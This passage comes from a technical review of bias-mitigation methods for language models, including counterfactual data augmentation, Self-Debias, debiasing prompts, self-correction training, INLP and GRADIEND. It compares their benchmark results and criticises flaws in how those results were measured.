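| GPT-2, CDA | 57.3 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 | 66.0 |

Ordinary CDA made BERT worse overall on ICAT because the model lost so much language ability. Context-CDA avoided most of that loss and reduced the stereotype score slightly more. The researchers also tested both methods on Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), the only model in the study large enough to count as an LLM. Its stereotype score fell over the first 25 epochs of fine-tuning and then levelled off, and Context-CDA again preserved language ability better than CDA. This is direct evidence that CDA can lower a stereotype score in a small LLM. However, the researchers did not test Llama on biographies or other tasks, and a larger model's rewrites could introduce new stereotypes.

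### CDA and dropout in full pretraining

Fine-tuning tries to correct associations that a model has already formed, so CDA might work better if it were applied from the start of pretraining. Testing this requires pretraining a model, which takes more than 500 GPU-hours even for a BERT-style model, according to Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. As a stand-in, they used a BERT-like model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours.

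The researchers first checked whether the small model reacts to debiasing as BERT does. Across several existing methods, the changes in bias and performance in the two models correlated at 0.98. This is encouraging, but it may overstate the similarity, because they tested few methods and used a statistic that finds the combination of bias and performance with the highest correlation.

They then added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the text 59% longer, and pretrained the model from scratch. CDA slowed learning at first, but performance came close to normal with longer training. Bias, measured as the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, stayed clearly lower than without CDA, and runs from four different random starting points gave similar results. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences without swapping. Performance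 dropped by a similar amount, but bias fell only a little. The swapping itself therefore causes most of the reduction in bias, which could not be established from the studies without such a control.

Deleting all toxic sentences also reduced bias, and it worked better than having Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) rewrite them politely. Having a language model randomly change references to gender and race throughout the text reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved performance. Trhlik and colleagues report the same pattern from an earlier study that pretrained RoBERTa on such text.

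All of these pretraining experiments used masked models. It is unclear whether anyone has applied CDA to the full pretraining of an LLM. Trhlik and colleagues say debiasing before or during pretraining is rare, mainly because of the cost, and caution that masked models cannot stand in for causal LLMs. Using a word list to swap terms throughout an LLM's pretraining data would also produce a very large number of false sentences like the one about the king. No small experiment shows how much these would damage a model that people rely on for facts.

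It is also unclear how many developers still use dropout when they pretrain LLMs. Webster and colleagues recommended keeping it because it seemed to make models less dependent on stereotypes. But developers use dropout to limit overfitting, which is mainly a risk when a model trains on the same text many times, as Trhlik and colleagues' small model did. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and developers using that much text have less reason to use dropout. They would have to add it specifically to reduce bias, and the evidence that this works comes from much smaller models.

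## Self-Debias and the prompts that followed it

CDA requires a list of words to swap and further training. Self-Debias, the method presented in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021), needs only a short written description of the unwanted behaviour and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses what the model has already learned about bias from its training text to make biased words less probable. Later researchers also relied on what the model had learned about bias, but asked it for an unbiased answer instead of changing the word probabilities.

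### Self-diagnosis

Self-Debias assumes that a model can detect bias in text, so the researchers tested this first. They gave the model a text in quotation marks, followed by "Question: Does the above text contain a threat? Answer:". They then compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

p(threat | text) = P("Yes") / [P("Yes") + P("No")]

For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, the result is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. The researchers call this self-diagnosis.

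They tested it on sentences written by GPT-2, using six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. The labels came from Perspective API, an automated service that scores text for these attributes. For each attribute, they used the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring sentences.

Larger models did much better. The smallest GPT-2 (117 million weights) was no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) was right 72.7% of the time on average. The largest version of T5 (11 billion), a model trained to restore missing parts of a text, was right 87.3% of the time.

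This was a fairly easy test because it left out sentences with middling scores. Only one of the six attributes, identity attacks, is directly about social groups. The results also depended on formatting, since removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model perform much worse.

### Lowering the probability of biased words

A program could use self-diagnosis to discard biased texts after the model has written them. But that wastes computation, and it fails if the model keeps producing biased text. Self-Debias instead intervenes at every token:

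1. Run the model on the input x as usual, which gives each possible next token w a probability P(w | x).
2. Put a sentence that invites biased text in front of the input, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:", and run the model again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first. The difference, Δ(w), is negative for tokens that the added sentence makes more likely.
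4. Reduce the probability of those tokens, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The formula for step 4 is

new P(w) ∝ α(Δ(w)) × P(w | x)

α(Δ) = 1 if Δ ≥ 0, and e^(λΔ) if Δ < 0

A larger λ gives a stronger correction. In the experiments, α could not fall below 0.01 because some probabilities would otherwise have rounded to zero.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The input is "The nurse said that", and only three words can follow.

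| Next word | Usual probability | With the added sentence | Δ | Result, λ = 10 | Result, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| he | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| they | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

With λ = 10, α for "she" is e^(−1), or about 0.37, which reduces 0.50 to 0.18. The three values add up to 0.68, and dividing each by this total gives the fifth column. "He" and "they" keep their original ratio of 3 to 2.

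Schick and colleagues saw this as the main advantage over asking for unbiased text. A writer who says that a text is not racist has probably written something related to race, so including that statement would change the probability of every word. Language models at the time also often handled negation incorrectly.

The example also shows a weakness of Self-Debias, which has no target such as equal probabilities for "she" and "he". It lowers the probability of any word that the added sentence makes more likely, and with λ = 50 it almost bans "she". The researchers found that the method often penalizes harmless words. It also assesses each word using only the text before it, although a later word might show that it was harmless.

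To reduce several kinds of bias at once, the program runs the model with a separate added sentence for each kind and uses the lowest Δ for each token. Each additional kind of bias therefore slows text generation.

### Results on GPT-2 and BERT

For the main test, GPT2-XL continued 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The table gives the share of continuations with an unwanted attribute, averaged over the six attributes. Lower perplexity means better prediction of ordinary text.

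| Method | Unwanted attribute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-Debias, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-Debias, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-Debias, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Banning 403 words | 27.2% | not reported |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 32.8% | 18.8 |

Crowdworkers who read continuations of 100 of the prompts confirmed the improvement. With λ = 100, the share they found objectionable fell from 25.2% to 12.7%, and they rated the writing slightly more fluent. The rise in perplexity therefore didn't make the text noticeably worse. This is good evidence that the method reduces toxic language in GPT2-XL, but toxicity is not the same as social bias.

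The researchers tested Self-Debias for social bias on masked models, using CrowS-Pairs. With λ = 50, the stereotype score fell from 60.5 to 56.8 for BERT-base, from 59.7 to 56.4 for BERT-large and from 65.5 to 58.8 for RoBERTa-large. The scores of the two BERT models fell by similar amounts despite their difference in size. BERT-base is about as small as the GPT-2 model that failed at self-diagnosis, so Self-Debias may depend less on self-diagnosis than the researchers supposed, though the models and tests differ too much to be sure.

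The score for sexual orientation got worse in all three models, rising from 67.9 to 77.4 in BERT-base. Schick and colleagues point out that both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory. In one pair, one sentence says that gay men can't be trusted and the other says the same of straight men. The added sentence may make both more likely, so the correction doesn't reliably push the model away from the stereotype. Even so, Meade and colleagues later found Self-Debias to be one of the more promising methods they compared.

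### The original algorithm on instruction-tuned models

Self-Debias needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens for both versions of the input, and must be able to change them before the program picks a token. It therefore cannot be used through services that return only text.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Mediator*, ran the algorithm on four instruction-tuned Llama models to compare it with their own method. They used BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The table gives bias scores before and after Self-Debias on questions that lack the information needed to answer them. A score of 0 is neutral, and a negative score means the model favours answers that go against the stereotype.

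| Model | Age | Physical appearance | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 11.9 → 10.5 | 4.8 → −5.6 | 9.7 → 10.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 23.6 → 5.2 | 13.0 → −21.0 | 8.5 → 5.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 24.1 → 11.3 | 26.9 → 14.4 | 17.4 → 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 17.9 → 8.8 | 21.7 → −3.0 | 14.9 → 15.3 |

The algorithm still affects these models, and it reduced age bias in all four. But it overshot, as in the example with the nurse. For physical appearance, the 13B model ended up further from neutral than it started. On disability, the 7B model already leaned slightly against the stereotype, and its score went from −1.7 to −12.4. The 7B model's average distance from 0 across all nine categories rose from 4.7 to 5.5.

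Self-Debias also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1.3 points on average. It tripled the time per question for the 13B model, from 0.050 to 0.153 seconds.

These results cover only choices between fixed answers. No known study repeats the original test of toxic writing on recent instruction-tuned models, although one may exist. The literature is hard to search because later papers use the same name for methods that only change the prompt. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), for instance, tests a method called "Self-Debiasing" on StereoSet. Of the prompting methods tested on Llama 3.2, only adding a prefix to the prompt reduced bias in all four categories, and only marginally.

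### Asking for an unbiased answer

Instruction-tuned models are much better at following requests than GPT-2 was, which makes the direct approach more practical. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic took up the idea of self-diagnosis but dropped the algorithm. They didn't define bias for the model or alter any token probabilities. They tested models of 810 million to 175 billion weights, all with preference training, under three conditions:

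- **Question only.** The model answers a BBQ question.
- **Instruction.** The prompt also asks for an answer that is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes.
- **Instruction and reasoning.** The model first writes about how to avoid bias, then answers.

On BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer, the largest model's bias score fell by about 43% with the instruction alone and by about 84% with both the instruction and reasoning. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that this ability, which they call moral self-correction, emerges at 22 billion weights.

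BBQ alone is weak evidence for that threshold because smaller models had bias scores near 0 even without an instruction, so there was almost nothing to correct. A second experiment supports the threshold better. The models filled in pronouns in sentences covering 60 occupations, and the researchers correlated the probability of a female pronoun with the share of women in each occupation. Without the instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size. The instruction reduced it only in models with at least 22 billion weights.

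With reasoning, the correlation in the largest model approached 0, mainly because the model switched to neutral pronouns. When the prompt instead gave the actual percentage of women in each occupation and asked the model to match it, the correlation approached 1. A user can therefore choose between two ideas of fairness by describing one in the prompt, which Self-Debias does not allow.

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the 22-billion-parameter threshold. That figure comes from one family of models, and instruction tuning has since improved, so it is unlikely to be a fixed limit. By contrast, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) tests models' behaviour and analyses their activations, and concludes that they are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves.

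Asking a model to avoid bias can also make it overcorrect. In a third experiment, Ganguli and colleagues described law students who differed only in race and asked models whether a professor should admit them to a class. Without an instruction to avoid bias, the 175-billion-parameter model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend Black students than white ones. When it was given the instruction and prompted to reason before answering, it was 7 points more likely to recommend them.

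The same instruction can also have opposite effects on two versions of one model, depending on the amount of preference training. With the instruction alone, the gap went from 15 points against Black students after 50 training steps to 10 points in their favour after 1,000.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested a wider range of decisions, using a language model to help devise 70 situations in which an organization might use one to make decisions about people. Without added instructions, Claude 2.0 was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people in some of the situations, and less likely to favour older people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination, significantly reduced both the positive and the negative discrimination.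 This result was better than that of the law school experiment, but the situations were hypothetical, and Karvonen and Marks later found that similar prompts fail in more realistic hiring tests.

In *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) tried two short prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model available only as a service. In the first, the model explains which answer options rely on invalid assumptions before it answers. In the second, it answers normally, and the user then tells it to remove bias by answering again. They tested the prompts on 15,556 BBQ questions, none of which gave enough information to answer them, and measured bias on a scale from −1 to 1.

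The score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 with the explanation and to 0.023 with the second answer. With the second answer, 19.5% of responses changed from wrong to right and 4.5% from right to wrong. Neither method needs token probabilities, so anyone who can send the model a message can use either.

However, "unknown" was the right answer to every question in this test, so a model that always chose it would have scored perfectly, even if it could no longer answer anything about people. The researchers also warned that multiple-choice results might not extend to free text, where they had noticed a difference that their test would not detect. GPT-3.5 suggested data modelling and cloud computing to a male data engineer who asked what to focus on, but "technical skills" and "soft skills" to a female one.

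### Less bias or fewer answers

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, examined both these prompts and the self-diagnosis that inspired them. For self-diagnosis, they showed models a BBQ context with an answer and asked whether the two contained bias. Half the answers were stereotypes that the context didn't support, and the rest were supported by the context. In one supported case, a man's child needed extra care, and the answer names him as the person whose job suffered because of family obligations.

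Llama 2 Chat (7 billion weights) labelled over 90% of these well-supported answers as biased. On questions about physical appearance, its average probability of "Yes" was 99.4% for the stereotyped answers and 96.6% for the supported ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did somewhat better, at 89.2% and 78.9%. Four other wordings of the question gave broadly similar results.

This doesn't directly contradict the 2021 results. Schick and colleagues used sample data to choose the cut-off between "biased" and "unbiased", so a model that leaned towards "Yes" could still score well. BBQ contexts also bring up stereotypes on purpose, and the question covered the context as well as the answer. Still, a three-point difference gives a program little basis for telling biased text from unbiased text. Llama 2, at least, seems to answer "Yes" based more on the topic than on whether anyone has drawn an unfair conclusion.

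Yang and colleagues then tested three debiasing prompts on BBQ: the request to answer again from Gallegos and colleagues, the instruction with reasoning from Ganguli and colleagues, and a prompt that ended with the words "The answer that does not contain bias", followed by the kind of bias. In each table cell, the first figure is accuracy on questions without enough information to answer, and the second is accuracy on questions with enough.

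| Model | No debiasing | Answer again | Unbiased ending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 44.9% / 44.0% | 34.5% / 55.1% | 57.7% / 33.3% | 62.0% / 32.7% |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 35.9% / 77.3% | 42.0% / 67.7% | 90.0% / 17.1% | 85.3% / 37.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.6% / 89.1% | 87.4% / 64.7% | 93.2% / 52.7% | 98.0% / 71.5% |

In nearly every case, the prompts made the models choose "unknown" more often, whether or not it was correct. With the unbiased ending, Mistral answered "unknown" to 77.1% of the questions it had enough information to answer. BBQ's bias score leaves out "unknown" answers when calculating how many follow a stereotype, so it can't detect these errors. When asked to answer again, GPT-3.5 lost 24.4 points of accuracy on answerable questions, a drop that Gallegos and colleagues could not have seen in their test.

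Yang and colleagues' own data contain some signs of a real change, so their description of the apparent progress as "false prosperity" is a little too harsh. When they removed the "unknown" option, Mistral chose the stereotyped answer to 57.3% of the unanswerable questions and the opposite answer to 41.6%. With the unbiased ending, the figures were 47.0% and 45.6%, so the prompt also weakened Mistral's preference for stereotypes. But accuracy on the answerable questions still fell from 87.8% to 66.4%.

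Asking for a second answer can also make newer models answer "unknown" more often. In a test that used CrowS-Pairs sentences rewritten as questions, the request raised the share of "unknown" answers from 40.3% to 86.7% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights). For the closely related Llama 3, the share fell slightly, from 41.6% to 38.1%.

### Training models to correct themselves

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to notice a stereotype but also to justify it. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a different method from the 2021 algorithm of the same name, tested this by forcing models to begin with a biased step. One such step states that chief executives need to be dominant and then turns to the male candidate. The models produced words such as "Wait" or "But" in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, but usually still reached the biased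 conclusion.

Asking models to revise their answers made results worse even without a forced beginning. The table gives average scores on six fairness tests and two tests of general reasoning.

| Model | First answer | After self-correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 70.4 | 63.7 | −6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct 7B | 77.4 | 70.9 | −6.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77.5 | 64.0 | −13.5 |
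| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 52.3 | 42.8 | −9.5 |

The results varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. Llama's accuracy on BBQ fell from 69.8% to 50.2%, and its score on mathematical word problems fell from 81.8% to 67.2%. But its score on UnQover, another test of stereotypes in question answering, improved from 33.5% to 57.8%.

Feng and colleagues then trained Qwen 3 to correct itself. They first fine-tuned it on BBQ questions with reasoning written by GPT-4o, teaching it to answer without bias and to repair a biased answer. Next, they used a form of preference training that compares a biased and an unbiased continuation of the same text and penalizes only the part after the biased step, so the model can keep any sound reasoning before it. Finally, they used the model to generate training data from unlabelled questions. For each question, the model started with a biased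 answer and revised it several times, and the researchers kept the result only if the last revisions agreed.

After training, the average for Qwen 3 rose from 77.5 to 81.7, and self-correction added 0.4 points instead of lowering the score by 13.5. Nearly all of the improvement was already present in the first answer, so a user would gain little by asking the trained model to check its work. On 1,000 ordinary BBQ questions, the number of errors fell from 89 to 26. This result is weaker evidence because the training used BBQ questions, though scores also improved on several other tests.

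Feng and colleagues report that the same training raised Llama 3.1's average from 52.3 to 81.4, with self-correction adding 0.1 points. But at three of the four stages of training, Llama's averages are identical to Qwen's. Two models that started 25 points apart are unlikely to match exactly, so the Llama figures may contain an error, and the evidence from Qwen is more reliable.

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues took their instructions from psychology instead. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), they adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people:

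- replacing a stereotype with a fairer interpretation
- imagining someone who contradicts the stereotype
- looking for details about the individual
- taking the other person's perspective
- recalling a positive encounter with a member of the group

The researchers turned each exercise into a three-step procedure. In the procedure for the second exercise, the model recognizes the stereotype, imagines a person who defies it and adds concrete details about that person. The researchers delivered the procedures as worked examples in the prompt, through fine-tuning on 500 debiasing examples plus 100 general ones, or as instructions for revising a first answer. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 3.5 (27 billion) on five bias tests, and compared the results with those of eleven earlier methods.

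The versions of guided revision with and without fine-tuning took the top two average ranks on every model, while fine-tuning alone helped only modestly. Bias fell by up to 14.8 points for kinds of bias that the training examples did not cover. The prompts by Gallegos and colleagues were among the stronger competitors, and the best earlier methods came closer to guided revision on the 70-billion-parameter model.

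All five exercises gave similar results on Llama 3.1. Raj and colleagues attribute the benefit to the psychological approach as a whole, but any detailed procedure for checking an answer might work about as well.

Revision helped Llama 3.1 here but lowered its score by 9.5 points in the tests by Feng and colleagues. The more detailed instructions may be part of the reason, but the two studies also measure different things. Feng and colleagues averaged scores that include accuracy, so unnecessary refusals to answer lower the result. Raj and colleagues ranked methods by how far their bias scores were from neutral, and on BBQ a model can approach neutral by answering "unknown" too often. They found that reasoning ability held up, but they measured it with questions about science and everyday cause and effect. Those questions don't test whether a model has become reluctant to draw justified conclusions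 about people, which is the damage Yang and colleagues found.

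## Comparisons of several methods on the same models

Researchers who propose a debiasing method usually test it with their own choice of models, word lists and scores, which makes it hard to tell which method is best. In 2021, Meade and colleagues ran the same tests on five methods, using BERT and similar models. Drechsel and Herbold later extended that comparison to two Llama models. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead compares newer techniques by judging the answers that chat models give.

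### Five methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Meade and colleagues tested CDA, dropout, INLP, Self-Debias and SentenceDebias on the base versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa and on the smallest GPT-2. For CDA and dropout, they trained each model for another 2,000 steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia. For INLP, they labelled Wikipedia sentences as containing a male word, a female word or neither, then ran 80 rounds on the masked models but only 10 on GPT-2, because more rounds made the results unstable.

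The table shows the results for gender. The SEAT column gives the average absolute effect size over six tests, where 0 is neutral. The other columns give stereotype scores, where 50 is neutral.

| Method | BERT, SEAT | BERT, StereoSet | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, SEAT | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 0.113 | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| CDA | 0.722 | 59.6 | 56.1 | 0.480 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
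| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 0.476 | 63.4 | 57.6 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.3 | 51.2 | 0.119 | 60.2 | 53.4 |
| Self-Debias | n/a | 59.3 | 52.3 | n/a | 60.8 | 56.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 0.251 | 56.1 | 56.1 |

Self-Debias has no SEAT result because it changes only the output probabilities, not the vectors that SEAT measures. INLP was the best method for BERT on all three tests. On GPT-2, every method made the SEAT result worse, but the original model had no statistically significant gender bias on SEAT for them to remove.

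CDA and dropout had almost the same effect on GPT-2's SEAT results for gender, race and religion. For race, CDA lowered the average effect size from 0.448 to 0.139, and dropout lowered it to 0.162. For religion, CDA lowered it from 0.376 to 0.138, and dropout lowered it to 0.134. Only CDA swaps words, so the most likely cause is the extra training on Wikipedia that both methods include. A control model trained on unaltered text with normal dropout would have settled the question, but Meade and colleagues did not train one.

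Repeating the experiment can also change the result. Meade and colleagues found that dropout raised BERT's SEAT score, whereas Galea and Borg started from the same score and found that dropout lowered it.

### Race and religion

The full results of Meade and colleagues cover four models and two sentence-preference tests, so each method has eight stereotype scores for a given kind of bias. The next table counts how many of those scores each method brought closer to 50.

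| Method | Gender | Race | Religion | Total out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debias | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| CDA | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Dropout | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| INLP | 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| SentenceDebias | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

A method that moved the scores at random would succeed about half the time, or less where the original score was already near 50. By this count, INLP and SentenceDebias worked for gender but did no better than chance for race and religion. Self-Debias worked for all three, and Meade and colleagues named it the strongest of the five. They also concluded that debiasing is less consistent for race and religion than for gender. The counts support this for INLP and SentenceDebias, the two projection methods, but not for the other three.

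INLP's failure on race is especially clear in BERT. The model's SEAT result for race rose slightly, from 0.620 to 0.639, and its CrowS-Pairs score for race rose from 62.3 to 68.0. The word list used for INLP may be part of the reason. Three of its six sets for race name places, such as "Africa", "America" and "Asia", so a classifier trained on it partly learns to recognize sentences about different continents. Removing that information does not necessarily affect stereotypes about people.

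Trhlik and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT and their small BERT-like models. SentenceDebias and INLP both lowered gender bias, but INLP aimed at race reduced accuracy without lowering the combined bias score. CDA lowered bias when aimed at either gender or race, though more for gender.

The counts give a change of 0.1 points the same weight as a change of 10, and many of the changes are small. Meade and colleagues repeated CDA and dropout with three random seeds. With dropout, BERT's average StereoSet score for gender was 60.27, compared with 60.28 for the original model, so the increase in the first table was noise. ALBERT's scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points for dropout on religion.

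The choice of test items adds further uncertainty. Drechsel and Herbold resampled the items and estimated a margin of about 1.9 points either way for BERT's StereoSet gender score. In the comparison by Meade and colleagues, only one of the five methods, INLP, changed that score by more than this margin. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs on religion, so the margin for its religion score must be much wider. SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's score on those pairs from 62.9 to 35.2, from a clear preference for stereotypes to a stronger one against them.

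### The cost in language ability

A stereotype score can improve because a model has become worse at language. In ALBERT, CDA lowered the StereoSet gender score from 59.9 to 55.9, the best result of any method on that model, but the language modeling score fell from 89.8 to 77.1. The ICAT score, which combines the two, fell from 71.9 to 68.1, so the model got worse overall.

Meade and colleagues also measured perplexity, where lower is better, on a set of Wikipedia articles. These are the figures for the models debiased for gender. The BERT figures use a variant of perplexity for masked models, so they are not comparable with the GPT-2 figures.

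| Method | BERT, perplexity | GPT-2, perplexity | GPT-2, language modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| CDA | 4.1 | 35.3 | 90.4 |
| Dropout | 4.2 | 37.4 | 90.4 |
| INLP | 6.2 | 42.5 | 91.6 |
| Self-Debias | 5.5 | 31.9 | 89.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 4.5 | 65.5 | 87.4 |

SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 its best StereoSet score for gender but more than doubled its perplexity. StereoSet's language score fell by only 3.6 points, so the model's ICAT score would still improve clearly. INLP raised the language score while increasing perplexity by 41%. Telling a meaningful word from an unrelated one is easier than predicting ordinary text, so StereoSet can miss a lot of damage. BERT's perplexity improved with CDA and dropout, probably because of the extra training on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test text.

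The damage mostly disappeared when Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. BERT's average of 77.7 changed by at most 1.5 points and GPT-2's average of 73.0 by at most 1.2. INLP lowered BERT's average by one point, but only because of one task; the average of the other eight rose slightly. The exception was ALBERT with dropout, which fell by 5.7 points on average. Its score on a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 55.5 to 12.4.

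Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn information that debiasing removed. They did not check whether the model also relearns the bias. Self-Debias only works while a model is predicting words, so they could not test it on GLUE, and its first place is based only on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

### GRADIEND and the extension to Llama

In *Modified Version of bias-bench for GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold adapted Meade and colleagues' code to test more models, including Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and its instruction-tuned version. They also tested BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. To the five earlier methods they added R-LACE, LEACE, several combinations of methods and their own method, GRADIEND.

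GRADIEND uses gradients, as training does, to change a model's weights. A gradient contains one number for each weight, which indicates how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. For example, for the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", GRADIEND computes one gradient with "she" as the right answer and another with "he". The two gradients are largely the same because they concern the same sentence, so the difference between them shows which weights matter for gender.

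The method then trains a small network to predict that difference from the gradient for the correct pronoun, g, after squeezing it into a single number, h:

h = tanh(a · g + b)

predicted difference = h × d + c

Here a, d and c are lists with one entry for every weight being edited, and b is a single number. The value of h ends up near 1 for one gender, near −1 for the other and usually near 0 for words unrelated to gender. To change the model, the researchers choose a value of h and a step size α, and compute

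new weights = old weights + α × (h × d + c)

They tried 15 values of h and 16 of α. For debiasing, they kept the combination that best balanced the probabilities of "he" and "she" without making either pronoun improbable or harming predictions on neutral text. The edited model runs like any other, but the training is demanding because a, d and c are each as long as the list of edited weights, so the small network has about three times as many numbers as the part of the model it edits.

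GRADIEND recognized gender about as well in Llama as in the older models, with a correlation of 0.99 between h and the correct label in both Llama versions. For race and religion, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.90 in Llama, compared with at least 0.95 in the five older models. Drechsel and Herbold attribute this to Llama's vocabulary, which keeps "he" and "she" as single tokens but splits many words for race and religion into several.

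### Results across seven models

Because different methods did best on different models and tests, Drechsel and Herbold ranked the methods on each model and averaged the ranks. A rank near 1 is best and one near 0 is worst. The table shows the main results for gender. The last column is the average change in StereoSet's language modeling score. An asterisk marks methods they did not run on Llama.

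| Method | Rank on StereoSet | Rank on SEAT | Average rank | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND and INLP | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 | −0.4 |
| CDA and INLP* | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | +1.0 |
| INLP | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 | +0.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.5 |
| GRADIEND | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | −0.7 |
| CDA* | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 | +0.2 |
| Self-Debias | 0.41 | n/a | 0.41 | −9.7 |
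| LEACE | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 | −0.5 |
| R-LACE | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.31 | −2.2 |
| Dropout* | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −2.1 |
| None | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0 |

These ranks are averages over the models, so they are not scores for Llama. The ranks for CDA and dropout come only from the five older models. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are.

LEACE and R-LACE did worse than INLP, although they remove gender information more efficiently. That efficiency may be the reason, because SEAT measures angles between vectors, and a method that changes the vectors as little as possible leaves most of those angles unchanged. The single projection that Haghighatkhah and colleagues tried on word vectors also got worse WEAT scores than INLP.

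Self-Debias lowered language ability by 9.7 points on average, compared with at most 1.9 points on any model in the earlier comparison. Unless the method behaved very differently on the models that both teams tested, most of this loss must come from BERT-large, DistilBERT or the Llama models. The version for race reduced language ability by only 1.2 points, so the wording of the added sentence may matter a lot.

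Drechsel and Herbold also used GRADIEND to make models biased towards women or towards men. These models got average ranks of 0.36 and 0.32, better than the unmodified models and close to LEACE. A good rank therefore does not show that a model treats women and men equally. A model that favours "she" for every occupation, for example, may have weaker stereotypes about nurses and engineers.

No method significantly improved the SEAT results for race or religion, and for race, none had a better average rank on SEAT than the unmodified models. Self-Debias ranked first for both, but only on StereoSet, and its version for religion lowered language ability by 9.6 points. GRADIEND produced a few significant improvements in individual older models, such as GPT-2 for race. The researchers think noisy training data limited GRADIEND's results, since "Christian" can be a first name and "black" an ordinary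 colour.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the older models on a small pronoun task without any debiasing. RoBERTa's stereotype score fell from 66.8 to 50.3, which is almost perfectly neutral. But its accuracy on the task was 63.46%, the same as for several other models, and two further runs scored 36.54%, which is 100 minus 63.46. Each of these models was probably giving the same answer to every question, so RoBERTa's neutral score is more likely a sign of damage than of fairness.

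### Judging what chat models answer

Xu and colleagues argue that comparing the probabilities of sentences is too far removed from how people use chat models. They instead judged the written answers of seven models, including Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Qwen 3 (8 billion) and GPT-4o mini.

Four of their eight techniques change only the prompts:

- **Self-Awareness** adds a warning about a kind of bias.
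- **Self-Reflection** asks the model to check its answer for bias and answer again.
- **Self-Help** has the model rewrite the question to remove bias, then answers the new version in a fresh session.
- **Chain-of-thought** asks the model to reason step by step about avoiding bias.

The other four change the weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on replies that go against a stereotype. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer such a reply over a stereotyped one. Safe RLHF rewards helpful answers and penalizes harmful ones. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to be more biased, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

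new weights = original weights − (biased weights − original weights)

All the methods except Safe RLHF used training examples from StereoSet. The tests were BBQ questions that lack the information needed to answer them, and FairMT-Bench, which has five-turn conversations with open-ended answers. The score is the percentage of answers that automated judges rated free of bias. The judges agreed with human raters on all the BBQ answers checked and on 94% of those from FairMT-Bench.

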